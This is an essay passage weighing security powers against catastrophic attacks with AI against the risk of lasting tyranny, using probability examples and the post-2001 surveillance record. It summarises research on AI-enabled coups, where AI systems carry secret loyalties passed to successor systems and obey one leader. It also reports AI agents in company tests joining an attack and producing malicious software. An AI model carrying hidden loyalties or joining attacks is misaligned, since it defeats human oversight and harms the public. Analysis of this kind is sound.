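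The worry applies directly to Bostrom's proposal, because he wants every country to cooperate in preventive policing so that plotters have nowhere to hide, which would also leave dissidents with no refuge from a tyrant. Ilya Somin similarly argues in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* that people harmed by a world government could not escape it by moving. Caplan also expects such a government to be justified as protection. In a later post for Econlib (2008), he describes exaggerated fears of doomsday becoming the reason to create a world government, which then turns totalitarian.

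One reader of his 2005 post replied that a world government would be less likely to turn tyrannical, because a would-be despot could not use a foreign enemy as an excuse for extraordinary powers. This argument is less reassuring when the government's main job is to catch hidden mass murderers, because it then has a permanent enemy whose numbers the public can't easily check.

Caplan puts a 5 per cent chance on a totalitarian world government emerging in the next thousand years and then lasting at least a thousand years. He calls this a guess and says he has never lost a night's sleep over it. 80,000 Hours thinks the risk is much lower because most long-lasting tyrannies would not be perpetual, but the two are partly discussing different risks, since Caplan's figure only requires a regime to last a thousand years. In a later version of its profile, 80,000 Hours gives a better reason for doubt.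 A regime would have to dominate a large part of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and political change, and no totalitarian state has come close to doing all that.

### Seizing a state without an army

Even the cruellest rulers have needed many people to obey them. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many soldiers held back, enough legislators got inside to vote against the decree, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after announcing it.

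Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that sufficiently advanced AI could remove this obstacle. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would no longer need those people's cooperation. The paper describes three ways this could help a small group take over:

- A head of state or military commander could insist on AI systems that were loyal to him personally, and use them to replace people who might refuse an illegal order.
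- Someone involved in building the systems could give them secret loyalties. The government might then install them throughout its army and administration without knowing whom they would obey in a crisis. Those systems could also pass the loyalty on to later ones that they helped to design.
- A few people, such as a company's leaders or some senior officials, could have sole access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

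A country can gain a lot of protection when its leader needs many people's cooperation to abuse power. Suppose a president needs all of 100 officers to obey an illegal order, and each has a 95 per cent chance of obeying, independently of the rest. The president's chance of success is 0.6 per cent. If machines that reliably obey replace 90 of the officers, it rises to 60 per cent. Real officers watch one another and tend to join whichever side they expect to win, so they protect a country less than this calculation suggests. But unlike machines built to obey, they can still hesitate when given such an order.

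The paper's argument concerns future systems, and nobody has carried out such a coup. AI cannot yet replace an army, and a government might keep people in the important positions. The risk also depends on who controls the systems and whether anyone else can inspect them, which the next section covers.

If the argument is right, strengthening a state makes it more attractive to the kind of small group that the added strength was meant to stop. A medieval usurper who captured a palace still had to persuade barons across the country to follow him, but someone who captured a modern state with automated police, complete records and a camera on every citizen could use them at once. In Gennaioli and Voth's model of early modern war, a rich treasury attracts attackers if the money does little to keep them out. A state with great infrastructural power and few people running it would be a similar prize.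 *Stable totalitarianism* likewise argues that totalitarian actors could capture institutions that centralise power.

The problem predates AI, as the Netherlands shows. By 1940 its peaceful and competent government had built one of the most complete population registers in Europe. The German occupiers used it to find Jews, and about three-quarters of the country's Jews died, a far higher share than in France. Historians cite the register as one of several reasons for the difference.

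Many more people want power than want to kill everyone. Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization if they could, might be one person in a million, but ambitious politicians, generals and executives are common, and some already work close to state power. Nearly all of them would refuse to join a coup, but if a few people could run the state, a coup would need only a few participants.

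### Amodei's two dangers

Dario Amodei takes both threats seriously in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026. He describes future AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what people might do with it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, called the essay a must-read, more for its remedies than for its warnings.

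Amodei fears that AI could give an angry loner the skills of a virologist. Until now, people with such skills have rarely wanted to kill with them. He says that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that AI might already be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. The laboratory trial that summer neither showed nor ruled out a doubling for beginners. He grants that angry loners may lack the patience for months of work, or may not want to use disease as a weapon, but calls this "very flimsy protection".

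He thinks people should also worry about the seizure of power, and "likely substantially more so". He notes that the need for human helpers limits today's autocracies. He lists the Chinese Communist Party first among the possible culprits, followed by democracies that lead in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, including by implication his own.

Amodei usefully explains why the threat of someone seizing power and the threat of mass destruction come from different people. Seizing power requires overcoming everyone else, so the most powerful actors are the most dangerous. Destruction may require very little power if it is much easier to cause than to prevent, so the danger comes from the most numerous actors. A policy that guards against only one of these threats can make the other worse. Amodei warns that AI-driven terrorism could kill millions, but that overreacting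 to it could lead to an autocratic surveillance state.

His solution is to take narrow measures against small groups, such as DNA screening and safeguards on AI models, while treating domestic mass surveillance as entirely illegitimate. He doubts that current American law would prevent such surveillance. He writes that the government could probably record every conversation on every street corner without violating the Constitution, and that AI could infer most citizens' loyalties from the recordings.

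Amodei has an interest in where the line is drawn, because Anthropic sells AI to American defence and intelligence agencies. He defends these sales by saying that democracies need AI to resist autocracies, and he compares democracies to an immune system that might turn on the body. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show how likely democracies are to turn on their own citizens.

### Four times as bad

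Some invented numbers can show what the cost premise requires. Suppose new powers would cut the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent but add a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of lasting tyranny. Let *A* be the harm from the attack and *T* the harm from the tyranny. Ignoring running costs, the powers are worth having if

0.004 × *A* > 0.001 × *T*,

which means that the tyranny must be less than four times as bad as the attack. Over fifty years, the powers would reduce the chance of an attack from 22 to 5 per cent, and increase the chance of tyranny from zero to 5 per cent.

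The table shows how many times worse than an attack the tyranny could be before the powers stopped being worth having.

| Yearly chance of attack | Powers add 0.01% a year of tyranny | Powers add 0.1% | Powers add 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 0.5% to 0.1% | 40 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Falls from 0.5% to 0.4% | 10 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Falls from 0.05% to 0.01% | 4 | 0.4 | 0.08 |

The answers differ by a factor of 500, and one could reasonably defend any of them. History can't narrow them down much, because a century without lasting tyranny would be 90 per cent likely if the yearly chance of it were 0.1 per cent, and 99 per cent likely if the chance were 0.01 per cent. The top row also uses an assumption that favours the state, that the powers prevent four attacks in five. The best estimate for ordinary terrorism was only a 28 per cent reduction for a large improvement in administration.

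How long the tyranny lasts matters even more. If each year of tyranny does a twentieth as much harm as the attack, the powers in the original example would be worth having if the tyranny lasted less than 80 years. They would be narrowly worth having if it lasted as long as communist rule in Russia, about 74 years. A thousand-year tyranny would be 50 times as bad as the attack, so the powers would be worth having only if they added less than 0.008 per cent a year to the chance of it. Caplan's estimate of 5 per cent, spread over a thousand years, comes to about 0.005 per cent a year. Powers that doubled that risk would add another 0.005 per cent a year, so they would still be narrowly worth having on these numbers.

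The harm from an attack might be permanent too, if it killed everyone. 80,000 Hours cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who classes both extinction and a dystopia that humanity can never recover from as existential catastrophes. By his test, a dystopia qualifies if it destroys nearly all of humanity's potential, even if the regime eventually falls.

If humanity could recover from neither an attack nor tyranny, the powers in the example would raise the average wait for the first disaster from 200 years to 500, although half the time that disaster would be tyranny. If people could recover from an attack but not from tyranny, the powers would be much harder to justify. They would reduce attacks from one every 200 years to one every 1,000, but they would bring a 63 per cent chance of permanent tyranny within those 1,000 years. A supporter of strong powers therefore has to say which disaster people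 could survive, as well as how likely each is.

### When an attack brings the tyranny

A free country that suffers a catastrophic attack may not stay free, so weak prevention endangers liberty as well as lives. The day after the Reichstag fire in February 1933, Hitler's government suspended basic civil liberties and never restored them. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, France kept a state of emergency for almost two years and then wrote some of the emergency powers into ordinary law. France remained a democracy, as the United States did after the attacks of September 2001, but those attacks killed far fewer people than an engineered pandemic could.

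The result of the example changes a lot if one catastrophic attack in five leads to lasting tyranny. Without the new powers, the yearly chance of tyranny is then 0.1 per cent (a fifth of 0.5). With them it is 0.12 per cent, because the powers directly add 0.1 per cent and a fifth of the remaining 0.1 per cent chance of attack adds 0.02. The powers therefore raise the chance of tyranny by only 0.02 percentage points, so they are worth having unless tyranny is at least 20 times as bad as an attack. If one attack in four led to tyranny, the powers would not raise the chance of tyranny at all, and someone who cared only about liberty would have no reason to oppose them.

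However, the new powers could make an attack more dangerous to liberty. Without them, a government that panics after an attack would first have to build a surveillance system, and people may calm down in the meantime. If the cameras and files already exist, the government can misuse them the same day. Suppose three attacks in five would then lead to tyranny, compared with one in five without the powers. The yearly chance of tyranny with the powers becomes 0.16 per cent, and the limit falls from 20 times as bad to less than seven times.

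The danger of emergency rule after an attack supports any method of preventing attacks, but some methods add far less to the risk of tyranny than others. Suppose that DNA screening and tighter laboratory security cut the yearly chance of attack from 0.5 to 0.2 per cent and add no appreciable risk of tyranny. Adding the broad powers to these measures could then cut the chance only from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent. Even if one attack in five led to lasting tyranny, with or without the powers, the powers would be worth having only if tyranny were less than 1.25 times as bad as an attack.

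## Can a state gain this power and stay free?

Officials could misuse even a narrow power such as DNA screening, so a country that strengthens its state also has to keep it accountable. The economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson argue in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) that a country can do both, but only if its state and society are each strong enough to check the other.

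### The narrow corridor

Acemoglu and Robinson distinguish three kinds of state. An absent Leviathan is too weak to protect people from one another. Its people may still keep the peace through a "cage of norms", customs that limit violence but also tightly restrict how everyone lives. A despotic Leviathan keeps order, but nobody can stop it from oppressing people. A shackled Leviathan is also strong, but society monitors, challenges and controls it, as Acemoglu writes in an essay for the Brenthurst Foundation.

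The corridor is the range in which a shackled Leviathan can exist. State and society must grow together to stay in it, because whichever falls behind can no longer check the other. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the race in *Through the Looking-Glass* in which Alice has to run just to stay where she is. According to MIT News' *The permanent struggle for liberty*, they think parts of Europe reached the entrance to the corridor in about 511, when the Frankish king Clovis combined Roman administration with the assemblies of the Germanic tribes. King John of England signed Magna Carta 700 years later.

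Acemoglu and Robinson (2022) model this formally in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*. The elites who run the state invest in its capacity, society invests in its ability to organise, and the two sides compete for power. Rulers have less reason to keep investing when the state is far ahead, but both sides keep investing when they are evenly matched, so a balanced state ends up with more capacity than a despotic one. Prussia and Switzerland both inherited institutions from the Holy Roman Empire, but on this account despotic Prussia developed less capacity than Switzerland. If that is right, Hobbes was wrong to think that a capable state needs unlimited power.

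The model also implies that the same shock can help one country and harm another. Suppose the race continues only while the state's power and society's power are within 15 points of each other, and fear of terrorism adds 15 points to the state. A country with its state at 25 and its society at 45 enters the corridor, because its state rises to 40. A country with its state at 50 and its society at 45 leaves the corridor, because its state rises to 65. The second country would have stayed in the corridor if its society had also gained 10 points.

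The evidence for the theory is weak. Murphy and O'Reilly (2023) used historical data on many countries to test whether a balance between state and society predicts improvements in both, and found very little sign that it does. Dixit (2021), in *Somewhere in the Middle You Can Survive*, objects that "state" and "society" are too broad. The state includes health ministries and secret police, for example, and society includes trade unions and militias. Such broad categories are hard to measure, which might explain the poor test results. This also makes it hard for a government to tell whether a new power would take it out of the corridor.

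### X-ray glasses

Samuel Hammond applies the idea to AI in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays from the Foundation for American Innovation. In the first essay, he imagines that everyone suddenly has cheap glasses that see through walls and clothes. Society could respond in three ways. The culture could change so that people stop caring about privacy. People could adapt by wearing lead underwear and rebuilding their walls. Or the state could ban the glasses and inspect what people wear on their faces. Hammond doesn't expect everyone to agree voluntarily not to use the glasses, because each person gains by using them whatever others do.

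Cultural change could help people accept nudity, but it would not protect them from a pathogen. That leaves adaptation and enforcement. Hammond wants to speed up defensive AI so that adaptation becomes the easier choice.

Hammond expects dangerous misuse of AI to be rare, but thinks the actions of a few people can lead to restrictions on everyone. Fewer than 2 per cent of Americans are allergic to peanuts, yet many shared places ban them. Likewise, the 19 hijackers of September 11, 2001 changed airport security for every passenger. Hammond thinks the United States overreacted, and cites an estimate that fear of flying led to 1,600 extra road deaths in the following year. He fears that many more places will operate like airports. Whether they do depends on how much the rules burden everyone else, though. Most people can easily do without peanuts but not without trucks, and no country banned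 trucks after the attack in Nice.

Hammond expects AI to be at least as destabilising as the printing press. He argues that cheap printing helped religious and political dissenters in England find one another, and so helped cause the civil war that began in 1642. Press controls collapsed in 1641, when Parliament abolished the court that enforced them. Hammond dates the collapse to 1643, when Parliament was trying to restore them. The earlier date suits his argument better because it comes before the war. But England had had printing presses since the 1470s, and the king and Parliament were also fighting over taxes, religion and control of the army.

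In a second essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond expects AI to weaken liberal governments relative to the rest of society, because companies adopt it faster and face fewer constitutional limits. For example, even if lie detection became nearly perfect, the Fifth Amendment would let an American suspect refuse the test, while an employer could secretly run it on a recording of an employee's face. AI could still enlarge the state by making officials easier to supervise. Hammond cites research by Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso on the American federal bureaucracy between 1817 and 1905, which grew as railways and telegraphs reached more of the country because politicians could supervise distant officials more easily.

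The third Foundation for American Innovation essay forecasts what happens if government barely changes. Slow governments lose one function after another, including protection against AI misuse, to private enclaves. Neighbourhoods buy their own drones and facial recognition. By the 2040s, cities that are run as companies search vehicles at checkpoints and test sewage for engineered pathogens, and few people without private security travel outside them. People who dislike one enclave's rules could move to another, if they can afford to. But enclaves would be poor protection against a contagious disease, because some residents would already be infected by the time tests detected the virus in sewage.

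### The forecast for 2024–27

The first period of Hammond's forecast runs until the end of 2027, and his record so far is mixed. He did best on AI agents. He expected some to get loose on the internet and infect computers, in a way that would remind experts of the Morris worm, which disabled thousands of machines in 1988. In August 2026 the research group METR reported that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anadolu Agency reported in July that a malicious software package made by Anthropic's Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. But both incidents began in the companies' own tests, and neither spread the way the worm did.

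He also expected AI to take over a lot of routine office work, with an economic effect like that of the corporate downsizing of the late 1990s. In August 2026 McKinsey found that 40 per cent of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, but the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings had stayed at 37 per cent. That month, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread job losses, although employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

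Two other predictions look premature or wrong. Hammond thought the vast majority of online content would be synthetic, but in 2025 the marketing firm Graphite estimated that AI was writing about half of new English-language articles. He also expected a global rush to nationalise computing infrastructure. The American government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, but Tom's Hardware reported that four private companies planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026. It is too early to judge his main claim, that governments will lose most of their functions to private enclaves in the 2030s.

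### Leaving the corridor on either side

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) considers how artificial general intelligence (AGI) would affect the corridor. The paper uses the term for AI that performs as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental work.

AI could push a country towards despotism by making surveillance and enforcement cheap. Many laws are tolerable only because officials enforce them loosely. In 2022, for instance, American regulators made Tesla recall software that let its cars roll through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers often do without being fined. If AI watched every driver, the rule would be enforced every time someone broke it. Replacing officials with AI could also leave very few people making the decisions.

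AGI could also push a country towards an absent state if private groups adopted it faster than government did. People could use it to hide money behind complicated financial structures or invent false identities, and billions of AI agents could generate more activity than regulators could follow. The same state could watch ordinary people closely while losing track of the most capable ones.

To stay in the corridor, Bullock and colleagues recommend technologies that protect privacy, with a legal procedure for overriding that protection in defined circumstances. They also want continued oversight of AI systems by human officials, more research on explaining how those systems reach decisions, and local trials of new institutions. Another suggestion is "digital twins", AI agents that would represent individual citizens' views to government. Even if the twins were right 99 per cent of the time,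 their mistakes could turn a 50.3 to 49.7 per cent victory into a defeat if they all favoured the losing side. These proposals are mostly directions for research, and Bullock and colleagues don't say who would stop a government that ignored them.

### Mutual restraint

In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that anarchy and unchecked hierarchy both threaten security, because people can be killed by their neighbours or by their rulers. His answer to both is an arrangement he calls negarchy, in which the parties restrain one another and no one is exempt.

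His main example is the United States between 1787 and 1861. The states gave up the right to make war on one another, but they kept their own militias, and the federal army was small. So they avoided both wars like those between European states and a central government that could easily dominate them. The example also shows the limits of the idea, because these restraints protected the states while millions of people remained enslaved, and the arrangement ended in civil war.

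Deudney thinks the amount of government people need depends on how badly they can hurt one another. Independent villages may be safe enough when an attacker can barely reach the next valley, but nuclear missiles make even a world of independent countries dangerous. He rejects a world state because its rulers would be another threat, but favours arms control in which countries bind one another. If small groups gain mass destructive capability, the same reasoning supports more government both within countries and between them, provided that someone can restrain each new power.

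### Six safeguards

Legislators can build such restraints into a security power when they create it. Each of the following blocks a different abuse.

| Safeguard | Abuse it blocks | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow mandate | Using a power meant for mass murderers against protesters or petty offenders | Officials read the law broadly, or legislators add new purposes |
| Court warrant | Searching people on a hunch or because of their politics | The judge hears only the government's side |
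| Independent audit | Concealing misuse | The government withholds files, leaves posts empty or dismisses the auditors |
| Privacy-preserving screening | Building up files on innocent people | Officials change what the system looks for, or remove the protection |
| Expiry date | Keeping an emergency power after the emergency | Legislators renew it out of habit or make it permanent |
| Divided control | One official or faction using the whole system alone | The parties collude, or disagree during a real attack |

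A DNA supplier can encrypt its orders so that a screening service can check them for dangerous sequences without being able to read the rest, which is roughly how the service SecureDNA works. But whoever controls the list of sequences decides what the service looks for. In 2021 Apple announced a system to compare users' photos with a list of known child abuse images before the photos reached its cloud storage. Critics warned that governments could force Apple to add other images to the list, and the company dropped the plan the following year.

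The best way to divide control depends on how many parties must agree. Suppose five bodies each hold part of the key to a surveillance archive, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt and a 10 per cent chance of being unavailable in an emergency.

| Who can open the archive | Chance that corrupt bodies can open it | Chance that nobody can open it in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
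| One body alone | 10% | 10% |
| Any three of the five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five together | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three of the five is better on both counts than trusting one. But if a single party appoints the heads of all five, they are not independent, and the risk of abuse could return to about 10 per cent.

### The powers of September 2001

The United States and its allies greatly expanded their security powers after the attacks of September 2001, and the record since then shows how these safeguards perform. The largest of the new American laws was the Patriot Act, passed that October. Sixteen of its provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005.

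| Power | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Fourteen of the sixteen expiring Patriot Act provisions | Congress made them permanent in 2006 |
| Wider access to business records, wiretaps that follow a suspect between phones, and monitoring of foreign "lone wolf" suspects | Lapsed in March 2020, except for older investigations |
| Searches of homes without telling the owner until later | Permanent from the start |
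| Collecting foreigners' messages from American companies without individual warrants (Section 702, 2008) | Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024 |
| Military force against those responsible for the attacks | No expiry date; presidents later used it against Islamic State |
| Indefinite detention of foreign suspects without trial in Britain | Ended in 2005 after a court ruling |

Narrow mandates often failed to limit surveillance. The government collected phone records in bulk under a provision covering records "relevant" to an investigation, and a secret court accepted its argument that nearly everyone's calls were relevant. The law did not restrict delayed-notice searches to terrorism cases. In the 2013 fiscal year, officials reported about 11,000 requests for these searches, of which 51 concerned terrorism.

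Warrants did better, but their value is hard to measure. Between 1979 and 2012, the court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance approved more than 33,000 applications and rejected 11. These figures leave out applications that the government changed or withdrew when judges objected. But judges relied on what the FBI told them when they approved the monitoring of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign, and in 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications.

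That case also shows why audits are useful, and so does Section 702. According to a court opinion released in 2023, the FBI had improperly searched Section 702 data more than 278,000 times, including for people arrested at protests. After the FBI tightened its rules, its searches for Americans' information fell from about three million in the year ending November 2021 to about 57,000 two years later, though one big hacking investigation had inflated the earlier figure. But auditors need the government's cooperation. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had no members from 2008 to 2012, and in January 2025 President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, leaving it without a quorum.

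Technical privacy protections proved easy to remove. Before the September 11 attacks, the NSA had tested a system called ThinThread, which encrypted information that identified Americans. The Baltimore Sun reported in 2006 that the agency later used part of the system without the encryption.

Divided control also had a drawback, because separate agencies had failed to combine what they knew about the September 11 hijackers. In response, the government shared files much more widely, which allowed one army analyst, Chelsea Manning, to copy about 250,000 diplomatic cables in 2010.

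Expiry dates forced Congress to vote, but legislators renewed the phone-records provision several times while many did not know how the government was using it. They ended bulk collection only after Snowden's disclosures. The provision finally lapsed in 2020, partly by accident, because the House, the Senate and the president could not agree on a renewal.

Expiry dates would work less well for powers against very rare attacks. Suppose a power stops every attempt at a kind of attack that somebody tries once every 20 years on average. If the power comes up for renewal after five years, there is a 77 per cent chance that nobody will have tried, and legislators will then have no more evidence for it than for a useless one. They would learn more from realistic tests, like the one MIT researchers ran on DNA suppliers.

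### Who enforces the limits

Acemoglu told MIT News that liberty comes from people organising to defend it, not from checks and balances or clever institutional design. The record after 2001 partly supports him, since safeguards often worked only when someone outside the government insisted on them.

Associations, courts and the press each supplied something the others lacked. Amnesty International and other groups challenged Section 702, but in February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed the case because they could not prove that the government had intercepted their messages. Four months later The Guardian published one of Snowden's leaks, a secret order requiring the phone company Verizon to hand over customers' call records. The American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, could now show that the phone-records programme affected it. It sued, and in May 2015 a federal appeals court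 ruled that the programme went beyond what Congress had authorised. The court could rule only because an association had sued, and that suit would probably have failed like the first one if the order had not been leaked.

Courts can bind a government that ignores criticism, but the government can often find a substitute for the power it loses. In December 2004 Britain's highest court ruled, by eight judges to one, that indefinite detention of foreign suspects violated their human rights. Parliament replaced detention with control orders, which could confine a suspect to his home for much of the day. These were less harsh than prison, but they let the government restrict more people because they also applied to British citizens.

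Journalists depend on sources and sometimes defer to officials. The New York Times held its story about the NSA's warrantless wiretapping for more than a year at the government's request before printing it in December 2005. Associations can also work against liberty, as clubs did in Weimar Germany. They check the government best when they are independent of it and have enough money and expertise to challenge it.

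All of these checks rely on people inside the government who are willing to talk. Automated surveillance would need fewer employees and so have fewer potential whistleblowers, just as automated armies would have fewer soldiers who could refuse to join a coup. A government that replaces analysts with AI would therefore have to give outside auditors direct access to the system's records, since there might be nobody left inside to talk to a journalist.
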